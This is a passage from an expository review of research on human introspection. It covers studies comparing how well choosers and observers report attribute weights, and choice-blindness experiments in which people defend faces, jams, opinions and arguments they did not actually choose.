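Beauvois and Cambon concluded that the two groups differed mainly in how they had judged, since their reports were much alike, with a correlation of .85. They preferred this explanation to the possibility that the second group had better access to their own judging because they still had the facts in mind. For example, students who had formed an impression tended to hold the car accident against the applicant, while those who had memorized the file thought it made her more sensitive to other people's problems. Most people would expect the second reaction. The impression group's reports described the other group's judgments (.85) far better than their own.

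Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the students who memorized the file put off judging until asked, then used their causal theories both to make the judgments and to explain them. If so, the students' reports were accurate because their judgments had followed the theories. The experiment had no observers, but a stranger with the same theories could presumably have been just as accurate.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

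The strongest evidence that choosers know something outsiders don't comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, which varied in such things as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of those they picked. Each study had between 235 and 251 participants after exclusions.

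The most thorough choice method is to add up an option's scores on all nine attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The option's value is then

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is a score and each w is a weight. People often use shortcuts instead. They may go by a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or ignore the sizes of the differences and note only which option is better on each attribute. The third shortcut can be combined with either of the first two, which gives six possible choice methods, including the full calculation.

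Different methods can lead to different choices even when the weights are the same. In an invented example, a woman choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.5 and gives the kitchen and quiet 0.3 each. Home A scores 1.0 for size, 0.4 for its kitchen and 0.4 for quiet, and Home B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, A gets 0.74 and B gets 0.61, so she takes A. If she notes only which home is better on each attribute and adds up the weights, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.6, so she takes B. Across a hundred choices, differences like this can reveal which method she is using.

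Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each person's choices to estimate that person's weights and most likely method. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated choosers. Only 40% of the real participants appeared to use the full calculation.

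The participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine the researchers had estimated. The correlations averaged .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to score perfectly. But excluding everyone who had used a single attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to .75, .82 and .52. The correlations also stayed high when Morris and colleagues left out attributes that participants said they had ignored, so people were not scoring well just by knowing what they didn't care about.

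Participants were less accurate about their method. They read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it fitted what they had done. In the two home studies, 35% and 36% got all three shortcuts right, and in the film study 47% did. Someone picking one of the six methods at random would be right about 17% of the time.

However, one in six is fairly easy to beat. Since 40% of participants used the full calculation, someone who knew nothing about the individuals and assumed they all used it would be right about 40% of the time. Other measures do suggest that participants had some real knowledge of their methods. For example, people who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. Still, most participants misdescribed their method in at least one respect.

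The gap between weights and method is hard to measure because a correlation and a percentage are different kinds of score. The percentage is also harsh, since one mistake about one shortcut counts as complete failure, and the fitting procedure will have misclassified some people who were right. But the gap makes sense. A woman may know that size mattered most to her without knowing whether she compared the floor areas or just looked for the larger number. This matters for goal-neutrality, which is a claim about how people reason, not what they care about.

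### Choosers against paid observers

Participants could have worked out their weights by thinking back over their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired new participants (observers) with some of the original ones (choosers). Each observer saw the same 100 pairs of options as the chooser, learned which option the chooser had picked each time, and had to click on it. Observers then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

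These observers had far more information than the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who had answered a few general questions. Even so, the choosers' average correlation for weights was higher by .17 for homes and .25 for films, so the observers averaged about .63 and .32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly, although the statistical evidence for this was much weaker than for the weights.

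The observers scored .63 for homes, so an outsider can learn a good deal about someone's priorities just by watching her choose. Part of a chooser's accuracy could come from watching herself in the same way, but this can't easily explain the choosers' advantage over observers who had watched every choice.

The correlations were larger than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 people in decision science, mostly faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, and asked them to predict the results. On average they predicted a correlation of .44 for the weights. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging .32. However, the group's prediction that 36% of participants would correctly describe their choice method was almost exactly right.

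Although people often knew what they had weighed, their accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that might explain this variation, including attention, reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and participants' own ratings of how reflective and insightful they were. None reliably predicted accuracy.

### Why the two studies differ

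The 2025 result does not refute the 1977 one, because the two studies tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues put every attribute in a labelled table, and each was a sensible reason to choose a home or a film. Nisbett and Bellows included influences that few people would think of, such as expecting to meet the applicant. A person could know exactly how much she cared about kitchens and still have no idea that she favours whatever she sees last. Morris and colleagues shuffled the options to keep order effects from distorting their results, but did not ask about those effects.

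The closest match in the 1977 experiment is the judgment of intelligence, where the influences were also obvious and the readers were also accurate. The observers were just as accurate, probably because people largely agree about what shows intelligence. People agree much less about whether a large kitchen is worth a noisy street. When tastes differ, a shared theory helps an observer less, and a chooser who knows her own tastes may be more accurate.

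The 1977 analysis would have hidden that advantage because Nisbett and Bellows compared averages across readers, whereas Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately. Many researchers in the 1970s and 1980s also assumed that everyone uses the full calculation. If a woman only notes which home is better on each attribute, weights estimated on that assumption describe a calculation she never did, so her accurate report may look wrong.

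Attention may also matter. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to describe it later. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that their own studies did not test people who were alert to their own thinking.

Morris argues in a companion paper, *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), that this could make a large difference. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on one part of a scene failed to notice a gorilla walking through it. Morris suggests that people miss much of their own thinking in the same way, and that they would become conscious of some of it if they attended to it. He expects this to work only for the larger steps in a process. Someone judging how common murder is might notice that she is trying to think of examples, but not how her memory finds them.

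Morris acknowledges that there is very little direct evidence for this idea. The 2025 experiments add none, because every participant was told to pay attention, leaving no group for comparison. MacCoun's 1983 master's thesis included such a group. He asked some participants to attend carefully while they evaluated 32 people, asked others to think aloud, and gave the rest no special instructions. Participants' reports were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This result does not support the theory, but one master's thesis can't settle the question, and a brief instruction is a weak form of training.

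### What the choosers may have known

Morris and colleagues do not claim to have proved that people observe their own choosing. A chooser might instead remember earlier decisions about where to live, or have a theory about herself, such as that she would hate a small home, and an observer would have neither. They doubt that such knowledge explains the choosers' whole advantage, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and similar respects also did no better than other observers. This second test is fairly crude, since two people of the same age and background can want quite different things from a home.

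A chooser might also be remembering a plan. After seeing ten tables of homes, a woman could decide to go by size from then on. When the experimenter asked how she had chosen ninety choices later, she would only have to recall that decision, which her observer never heard. Nisbett and Wilson had always accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do, so they could accept this result too. She would still know something that caused her choices, rather than making up a story afterwards. The explanation works less well for people who weighed several attributes, because hardly anyone decides in advance that the kitchen should count for about half as much as the size.

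The tables may have made such plans unusually easy to form. Morris and colleagues point out that real choices rarely come with their attributes listed, and that less explicit influences may be harder to notice. Repeating a low-stakes choice a hundred times could push people towards simple methods that are easy to describe, but it could also make them choose out of habit and pay less attention. People might weigh the attributes differently when actually renting a home. The models also assume that each person kept to the same weights and method throughout. Morris and colleagues think that errors in the models would mostly make participants look less accurate than they were.

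They propose an experiment that would bring the two lines of research together. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, in ways they would be unlikely to predict. If people who had seen such a cue could correctly report how their choices had changed, neither a general theory nor a plan would easily explain their accuracy.

Choosers did much worse in a later study of food choices. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied in nine attributes, and asked them to rank the attributes. For only 12.9% of them, the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices was the one they ranked first. Random guessing would give about 11%.

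That could mean people know very little about how they choose food, but 27 choices are not many for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately took a large number. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have been right about themselves when the estimate was wrong. People also have firm ideas about what they ought to eat, and their rankings may reflect those ideas more than their choices do.

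## Choice blindness: defending the face you did not choose

Comparing people's reasons with an estimate of the true causes can mislead if the estimate is poor, as Farber's may have been. A group of cognitive scientists, mostly at Lund University in Sweden, avoided this problem by changing what people thought they had chosen and then asking why they had chosen it. If a participant picked a photograph of a fair-haired woman but says it was for her dark hair, we know that reason is wrong even if we don't know the real one.

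In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) called their main result choice blindness, which means failing to notice that the option you are given is not the one you chose.

### Two photographs and a hidden card

Suppose Lena volunteers for what she believes is a study of facial attractiveness. The experimenter holds up two greyscale photographs of women, one fair and smiling, the other dark and solemn, and asks which she finds more attractive. Lena points to the fair woman. The experimenter has hidden a second card, showing the dark woman, behind that photograph. He lays the cards face down and slides the hidden one to Lena, covering the photograph she chose with his sleeve. About two seconds after the faces disappear, she picks up a picture of the woman she rejected, and he asks why she chose that face.

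In the experiment, 120 people each chose one face from each of 15 pairs. On the seventh, tenth and fourteenth choices, the manipulated trials, the experimenter swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. He asked for reasons after those three choices and after three ordinary ones. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had no time limit.

Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. When an interviewer later asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd, their answers revealed only one more detection. The interviewer then became more specific, eventually explaining the trick and letting people who thought they had noticed something look through their pictures for the swapped ones. Even counting every swap identified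 this way, including by people who also picked out unswapped pictures, participants detected no more than 26% in total.

The similarity of the two faces had no detectable effect on how often people noticed a swap. Unlimited time did help, but even people with unlimited time to choose between very different faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot. A person who misses one swap may well catch another, since 13 of 22 participants in an earlier, computer-based version caught at least one of five.

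Before explaining the trick, the interviewer described an experiment with secret swaps and asked participants whether they would notice them. Of those who had missed all three swaps in their own session, 84% said they would. They seem to have relied on a reasonable theory about their own minds, that people keep track of what they have just chosen, even though it had been wrong three times in the past few minutes.

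### Reasons for the wrong face

Most people who missed a swap had no trouble explaining why they preferred the face they had not chosen. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap scored the reports for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices. After a swap, people did not laugh more, say less, or fail more often to give a reason. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of the reports.

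Many answers could have been about either woman. If Lena says she chose someone with a nice face, nobody can tell which face she means. But some people gave a reason that fitted only the face in their hand, as Lena would if she said she had chosen the woman for her dark hair, even though she had rejected the dark-haired woman a few seconds earlier. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, as Lena would if she held the solemn photograph and said she had liked the woman's smile. Johansson and colleagues put a report in either category only when all three raters agreed.

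They regarded the first kind of answer as indisputable confabulation and the second as unquestionably truthful. The second label is a little too strong. Lena is right that the woman she chose was smiling, but she could remember the smile even if it didn't affect her choice, just as Anna could remember picturing her walk to work. The first label is safer, though Lena might have heard the question as a request to say something nice about the woman in the picture. In that case "she has lovely dark hair" would be a justification, while "I chose her because she had dark hair" would still be a false claim about the past.

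Lena cannot be right about the dark hair. If she really missed the swap, her answer shows that a healthy person can sincerely give a false reason for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson could not show this about any particular person, since any one student in their word-pair study who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it might have been right.

The face experiment would tell us less about how often people invent reasons, because Lena's mistake begins with the experimenter's deception. The card in her hand is normally excellent evidence of what she chose. Once she accepts that she chose the dark woman, it is sensible to look at the picture for something she might have liked. The shoppers who praised identical stockings were mistaken about their reasons even though nobody had misled them about which pair they had picked.

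### Politeness

A confabulator has to be sincere. If Lena saw the swap and played along to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, she was telling a white lie. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this possibility in a commentary on the 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues. Johansson and colleagues replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were utterly surprised to learn of the swaps. They also thought it would be odd for someone who had secretly noticed a swap to insist later that she would have noticed one.

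That is a good point about the people who missed every switch, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Up to half of the detections in the 2005 experiment emerged only when the interviewer asked more pointed questions. Some of these people may have kept quiet until the interviewer made it easy to speak, while others may have guessed when they looked through the pictures.

*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Johansson and Hall helped to supervise, reviews several studies that looked for signs of politeness. People who were especially compliant or keen to make a good impression were no more likely to miss swaps. Pärnamets and colleagues measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. Pupils widened when people reported a swap, but when a swap went unreported, they looked much the same as on trials without one.

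However, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, also measured pupils and present their results as evidence of covert detection, in which people notice a swap but do not report it. Because the results conflict, pupil size cannot settle whether people notice the swap. Even a wider pupil would not prove that someone noticed and stayed quiet out of politeness, since the body might react to a mismatch that the person is not aware of.

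*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People may find it easier to tell a clumsy experimenter that he has handed over the wrong card. But they may also check the card more carefully when they don't trust him, so the result does not show that people notice swaps and keep quiet when the experimenter seems reliable.

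A better test makes reporting swaps part of the task. Vogel recruited 200 people online, who chose between faces and then said which facial feature had mattered most. Eight of their choices came back swapped, and they could press a button to say they had preferred the other face. Half of the people knew nothing about the swaps and missed 58% of them. Vogel told the other half to expect swaps and look for them, but they still missed 24%.

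Politeness can hardly explain that 24%, because these people were online and the experimenter wanted them to report swaps. Some may not have been paying attention. Johansson and his co-authors were roughly right when they wrote in 2005 that most people would spot the swaps immediately if that were their task. The drop from 58% to 24% suggests that more than half of the usual misses happen because people have no reason to check. Among people who didn't know about the swaps, the later the first swap came, the less likely they were to catch it, presumably because they had learned to trust what they saw.

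Warnings do not always help this much. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports an experiment in which warned eyewitnesses detected swaps sooner but not more often. Vogel's experiment also provides more evidence about noticing swaps than about confabulation, because people named a feature instead of explaining their choices in their own words.

### Poor memory and weak preferences

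Forgetting probably doesn't explain why Lena defended a face she did not choose. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 participants to rate on a ten-point scale how sympathetic they found 20 faces. The researchers then asked them to explain some of their ratings, three of which had been secretly changed by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. After a short break, the researchers told them that some ratings had been false, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ones. Participants gave the false rating in only 3% of cases, and they remembered their original ratings no better when they had caught the change than when they had missed it.

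So these people usually still had access to the information that would have corrected them, but had not used it. Vogel's review supports this, citing a study in which people scored 84% on a recognition memory test after a choice-blindness task. Forgetting plays some part, since people tend to catch fewer swaps when the gap between choosing and seeing the result is longer, but it can't be the whole explanation. Bortolotti's point that ordinary confabulators typically cannot access the information that would correct them does not seem to apply here.

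Lena might also not have cared much which face she got. Moore and Haggard thought that few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. They suggested that it is easier to make up a reason for such a choice than to accept that you pointed at one photograph and got another. Weak preferences probably contribute. According to Vogel, several studies found that people catch more swaps when their original preference was stronger.

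But people were not choosing at random, since they usually choose the same face again if nobody has swapped it. Indifference explains Lena's failure to object better than it explains the reason she gives. If she hardly cared which face she chose, she could say so, but she gives the dark hair as her reason. Later experimenters have tried swaps with tastes, political opinions and even people's own arguments, where indifference is a less obvious explanation.

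### Remembering the choice with help

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) suspected in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* that asking "why?" was part of the problem. The question prompts people to justify themselves, which is easiest to do by looking at the photograph in front of them and saying what is nice about it. The team repeated the experiment with 30 management and engineering students, using photographs from the Lund group's second study and setting no time limit.

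Each student was due to face three swaps. After two of them, the experimenter asked the student to look at the picture carefully and say why he had chosen it. After the other, the experimenter left the picture face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes interviewing the student about his choice. He asked the student to mentally return to the moment when the photographs appeared, hearing the question and seeing the two faces again. Then he asked what had happened first and what came next, such as which face the student had looked at and how he knew he had decided. The experimenter never asked why, and if the student began to explain or generalize, he brought the student back to that moment. The student turned over the picture only at the end.

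The students detected 80% of the swaps that came with a guided interview and 33% of the others. The 33% is close to the 36% that Petitmengin and colleagues report for people with unlimited time in the 2005 experiment.

The 80% is 20 of 25 guided trials, although the paper elsewhere gives the number of guided trials as 24. Students noticed the swap on turning over the picture in only 8 of these 20 trials. In the other 12, they identified it in the closing interview, sometimes only after the experimenter had explained the trick. These later detections are less convincing because a student who learns that some pictures were false might well suspect the one he had spent half an hour discussing. One student did identify a picture as the one from when "you asked me a lot of questions". Still, students immediately noticed more of the swaps with guidance (32%) than without it (10%).

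The interviewer had swapped the pictures, so he knew which answer would reveal the trick. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that he had not given hints about the faces. They added that encouraging students to remember was the whole purpose of the interview. That is fair, but it would be hard to rule out that his tone or persistence influenced the students' answers.

It is also unclear what the guidance improved. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the students had not memorized the guided faces any better when choosing, since they didn't know which choice would lead to an interview and didn't spend longer on it. The long delay should have made the swaps harder to catch. They conclude that repeatedly recalling the pictures and the moment of choice was what helped.

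This argument is convincing, but it mainly concerns memory for content. To catch a swap, Lena only needs to remember which woman she chose, not how she compared the two or why she preferred the fair one. Among the guided students, most of those who caught the swap had described keeping an image of one face in mind while they looked at the other. Those who missed it had mostly gone by the feeling each face gave them. We would expect this if catching the swap depended on having a good mental picture of the face.

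The interview may also have made students more vigilant, since anyone who has discussed a face for half an hour will probably look at it closely. Asking the other students to look carefully is a weak control for this. A useful comparison group would spend just as long recalling the two photographs but never discuss how they chose. If that group caught as many swaps, better memory and closer attention would be enough to explain the result.

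Petitmengin and colleagues go further and argue that, because the students remembered the moment of choice reliably, their descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. One student said he had laid one face over the other like a tracing, and another had imagined saying hello to the woman to see how she would react. The guided reports averaged 2,900 words, about choices that took roughly three seconds. Some of the descriptions may be accurate, but remembering a face does not confirm them. Petitmengin and colleagues mention a better check, recording eye movements to see whether a student who says he started with the left-hand picture did so.

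Their study does weaken the conclusion that someone who defends the wrong photograph when asked "why?" has no better information, because she may never have tried to remember.

### Are ordinary reasons invented too?

People talked about choices they had not made with as much detail and confidence as about choices they had made. Johansson and colleagues therefore suggested that the reasons people give for their actual choices might arise in the same way. In what they called a radical reading of their results, "confabulation could be seen to be the norm", and anyone who thought a report was truthful would have to argue that it was.

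In their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues looked harder for differences between reports about chosen and unchosen faces. They compared more than 30 features of the language in 391 reports from a new experiment with 80 people, including pauses, hedges such as "I suppose", and markers of lying. When people spoke for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 reports, and with so many comparisons, two small differences could easily arise by chance. Using the same methods, the researchers found more than twenty differences between men's and women's reports, so the methods could detect at least some differences. The researchers acknowledged that failing to find a difference does not prove that there isn't one.

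Even if the reports were indistinguishable, they could have different sources. Johansson and colleagues mention that untrained people do little better than chance at telling lies from truths by the language alone, and that specialized software gets only about 60% to 65% right. We do not conclude from this that honest people are inventing their accounts, as liars do, rather than remembering. The number of ways to praise a face is also limited, and "I liked her dark hair" gets the same score for detail and certainty whether or not it is true.

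Lena might rely on memory when it fits the photograph and guess when it doesn't. She would mention a smile she remembers if she can see it in the photograph, and find something else to say if a swap has removed it. Or, as Petitmengin and colleagues suspect, she might always describe whichever picture she is holding. Her reasons for ordinary choices would then often be true, because the features she likes now are probably the ones she liked a few seconds ago. But she would have no memory to support them, so they would be confabulated by Bortolotti's definition.

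We cannot tell from the wording of the reports which of these is right. But some people mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen while holding the wrong picture, so they must have been drawing on memory. Vogel has also compared brain activity during the two kinds of explanation, which is a more direct way to look for a common source.

Johansson and colleagues were more cautious in their reply to Moore and Haggard, who had taken choice blindness to suggest that introspection in general is confabulated. They said the method is neutral on that question, and their results suggest only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. To find out whether an ordinary reason is true, researchers still have to work out what influenced the choice, as Morris and colleagues did for choices about homes and films.

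## Choice blindness in tastes, opinions and reasoning

People often fail to notice when an experimenter has swapped a jam they chose, or a moral or political opinion they gave, for a different one. This happens even though most people know what kind of jam they like, and many would say that their moral and political opinions are part of who they are.

### Jam and tea

For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stand in a Swedish supermarket and said they were checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. Each of 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas. After each pair, they picked a favourite, sampled it again and explained why they preferred it. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so the experimenter could turn them over and serve the rejected one from the jar the shopper had picked. The experimenter did this once per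 shopper, with either the jam or the tea.

The shoppers noticed only about 14% of the swaps on the spot. The figure rises to about a third if we include people who said later that they had noticed, and people who remarked that the sample now seemed stronger or sweeter but did not realize it was the wrong one. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between teas smelling of mango and of aniseed, shoppers by this generous count detected fewer than half the swaps.

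The participants found the samples fairly easy to tell apart, with average ratings of 7.3 for the jams and 8.0 for the teas on a ten-point scale of ease. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as people who had faced no swap. But comparing two jams is easier than recognizing one of them a little later, when you have no reason to suspect a swap.

Hall and colleagues promised half the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting this to make them pay more attention. The promise made no difference to how many jam swaps shoppers noticed, and with tea, those promised a gift noticed fewer swaps (20%, against 46% for the others). Shoppers expecting a gift may have felt too grateful to complain, or some of the others may have claimed to notice swaps they had missed. The result doesn't support the idea that people miss swaps because nothing depends on their choice,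 although a packet of tea is a small reward.

### Moral and political opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with twelve statements. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss three of their answers, a slip of paper had come away and exposed a different wording of two of the statements. A woman who had strongly agreed that such surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter then repeated this opinion to her as a question, so that she could not misunderstand it.

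Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting those they mentioned only afterwards. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who objected usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The missed reversals moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on average, so they were not limited to questions people hardly cared about.

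Three raters then read what participants had said, without knowing their original answers. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The more extreme the original answer, the more strongly participants tended to argue for the other side.

There are good arguments both for and against surveillance, and someone who follows the news has probably heard both, so she can defend either side without making anything up. Her mistake is to think these arguments explain the mark she made on the form.

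Late in the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) asked 162 volunteers how they intended to vote and what they thought about twelve issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as the tax on gasoline. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original, changing about seven answers per person. When the volunteers explained some of the changed answers, they corrected only 22% of them. The experimenter then added up which coalition each person agreed with more often. The total favoured the wrong coalition for 92% of the volunteers, and all of these people accepted it as their own.

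Some then reconsidered their vote. On a 100-millimetre line between the two coalitions, voting intentions moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the side the false answers favoured, compared with less than 2 millimetres among people whose answers had not been changed. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were willing to consider changing sides. This includes 10% who switched coalitions and 19% who went from a firm intention to being undecided, but also 18% who had been undecided from the start.

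It was sensible for someone to reconsider her vote if she believed she had just learned that she agreed with the other side on most issues. Ignoring the total could be sensible too. About half of those whose vote did not change mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

The effect on votes is also less reliable than the failure to notice swaps. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, reports no change in voting intentions. *Depolarizing American voters* describes a milder effect, in which false feedback made both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

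### Shifting towards the false answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers revealed the trick within minutes, so nobody could tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before revealing it.

Suppose Jonas takes part in the study. On a tablet, he rates his agreement with twelve political statements from 0 to 100, and gives 80 to the statement that all schoolchildren should be offered free homework help. The experimenter then goes over four of his answers with him, two of which the tablet has moved to the other side of the scale. His mark for homework help is now at 25. In one group, participants only read out each statement and said where their mark was and what it meant. In the other, they also explained why they held that view. Participants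 in both groups could press a button to change an answer. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week after that.

The 140 participants in the first experiment corrected 48% of the swaps, and the 232 in the second corrected 50%. Their opinions hardly changed on statements where the tablet had not altered their answer, but after a missed swap they moved towards the false answer. In the two experiments combined, people who had only confirmed the false answer had shifted by about 20 points a few minutes later, and people who had also given reasons had shifted by about 30. A week later the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points.

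These figures leave out everyone who corrected the swap, and those who missed it had been less sure of their answers. It is fairer to compare all the swapped answers with all the untouched ones, because the tablet chose at random which to swap. That comparison gives a shift of 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and between 5 and 7 after a week. These shifts are smaller than the earlier figures partly because they include people who corrected the swap.

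Whether giving reasons adds to the shift is less certain. When Strandberg and colleagues counted every swapped answer, corrected or not, the two groups did not differ reliably. People who had to give reasons corrected slightly more swaps, so those who still missed one may have had especially weak opinions. Among people who missed a swap, those who talked for longer did not shift more.

The shift may also last longer for some choices than for others. Strandberg and colleagues mention that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that a similar effect with faces had disappeared within a week.

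Strandberg and colleagues think that people work out their own attitudes partly from what they seem to have said, much as they would work out someone else's. Jonas has some memory of being in favour of homework help, but the tablet seems to show he is against it. A few minutes after people missed a swap, their attitudes had shifted on average by about half the distance the tablet had moved their answer, as we would expect if they gave the memory and the tablet equal weight. Vogel found that when people explain choices they did not make, they use a brain network that they also use to understand others. This fits the account, although people could use the same brain regions in different ways.

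### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, reversed the trick by presenting people's own reasoning to them as somebody else's. They gave 237 people online five logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to write an argument for the answer they chose. In a similar, invented problem, some of a library's books are atlases, and nobody may borrow an atlas. It follows that some of the books are not for loan, but a tempting wrong answer is that none of the books are for loan.

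Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and a different answer and argument from another participant, and could change their answer. On one problem, the researchers had switched the two, presenting the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's and reminding her of an answer she had not given.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they wrongly believed was theirs. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed, and 58% of the rest rejected their own argument. People judged these arguments better than we might expect, rejecting 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers in the first experiment and 69% in the second, but only 41% and 43% of their arguments for right answers.

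Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are more critical of an argument when they think someone else made it and they disagree with it. In the second experiment, participants also gave a quick, intuitive answer before they were asked for an argument. Most kept that answer after arguing for it, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Writing the argument seems to have done little to help them check the answer.

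However, people could reject an argument without finding anything wrong with it. A participant who stuck to the answer with her name on it would have rejected her own argument, just as Jonas might stand by a mark he never made. Sticking to the labelled answer would not explain why people rejected arguments for wrong answers more often. But a participant who had been wrong now saw the right answer labelled as hers, and she may have recognized that it was right without seeing the flaw in her old argument.

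*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a *Discover* magazine article about the study, raises another doubt. The main results leave out everyone who claimed to notice the trick, and these people tended to be the better reasoners. Some of those who remained may have been paying little attention to the problems or their own answers. Inattention would help explain why they didn't recognize an argument they had written a few minutes before, but it would not easily explain why they could tell their good arguments from their bad ones.

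### Who notices a swap

People in the surveys tended to notice more reversals when their opinions were strong. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people had rated their confidence at an average of 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected, and 58 for those they let stand. In the moral survey, people with more extreme answers also caught more reversals, but they still missed 31% of those involving answers at the very ends of the scale.

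This could be partly because reversing an extreme answer changes it more. In the moral survey, a 9 became a 1, but a 6 became only a 4. In the election survey, however, the size of the change made no detectable difference.

People's general descriptions of themselves predict less well whether they will notice a reversal. In the moral survey, people who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more reversals than others did. In the election survey, neither political engagement nor general certainty about politics made a difference, and Strandberg and colleagues also found no effect of political involvement. Someone can care a great deal about politics without having thought much about a particular issue, such as homework help. One result in the moral survey hints at the contrary, as politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles.

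Supermarket shoppers noticed more swaps between the most different pairs of jams and teas than between the most similar pairs, although similarity had made no detectable difference with faces. Shoppers who liked one sample much more than the other were more likely to notice the swap for jam, but not for tea. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that young people were no better at noticing swaps in choices that concerned them more closely.

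Careful thinkers do seem to catch more swaps. Strandberg and colleagues gave people a three-question test of whether they check a tempting first answer. One question asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the right one is five. People who did better on the test corrected more swaps. In the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 64% of those who had solved the switched problem said they noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. Strandberg and colleagues could not say whether high scorers remember their answers better or think harder about whether the answer in front of them makes sense.

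People may also react to a swap without noticing it. The Argentine study reports that people were less confident in swapped answers even when they had missed the swap, though the shoppers' confidence did not drop. People can also object for reasons that have little to do with what they want, since Vogel found that they sometimes reject the option they had wanted if they seem to have got it through the wrong action.

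### A mistaken report or a changed mind

When Jonas misses the swap and argues against free homework help, he might be wrong about his opinion, or he might have changed it. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, call these choice error and choice change. In choice error, Jonas still favours homework help while he argues against it, so he does not know his own mind. In choice change, he has come to oppose it because he believes he said he opposed it. He is then right about what he thinks, but he doesn't realize that his opinion is new or what changed it.

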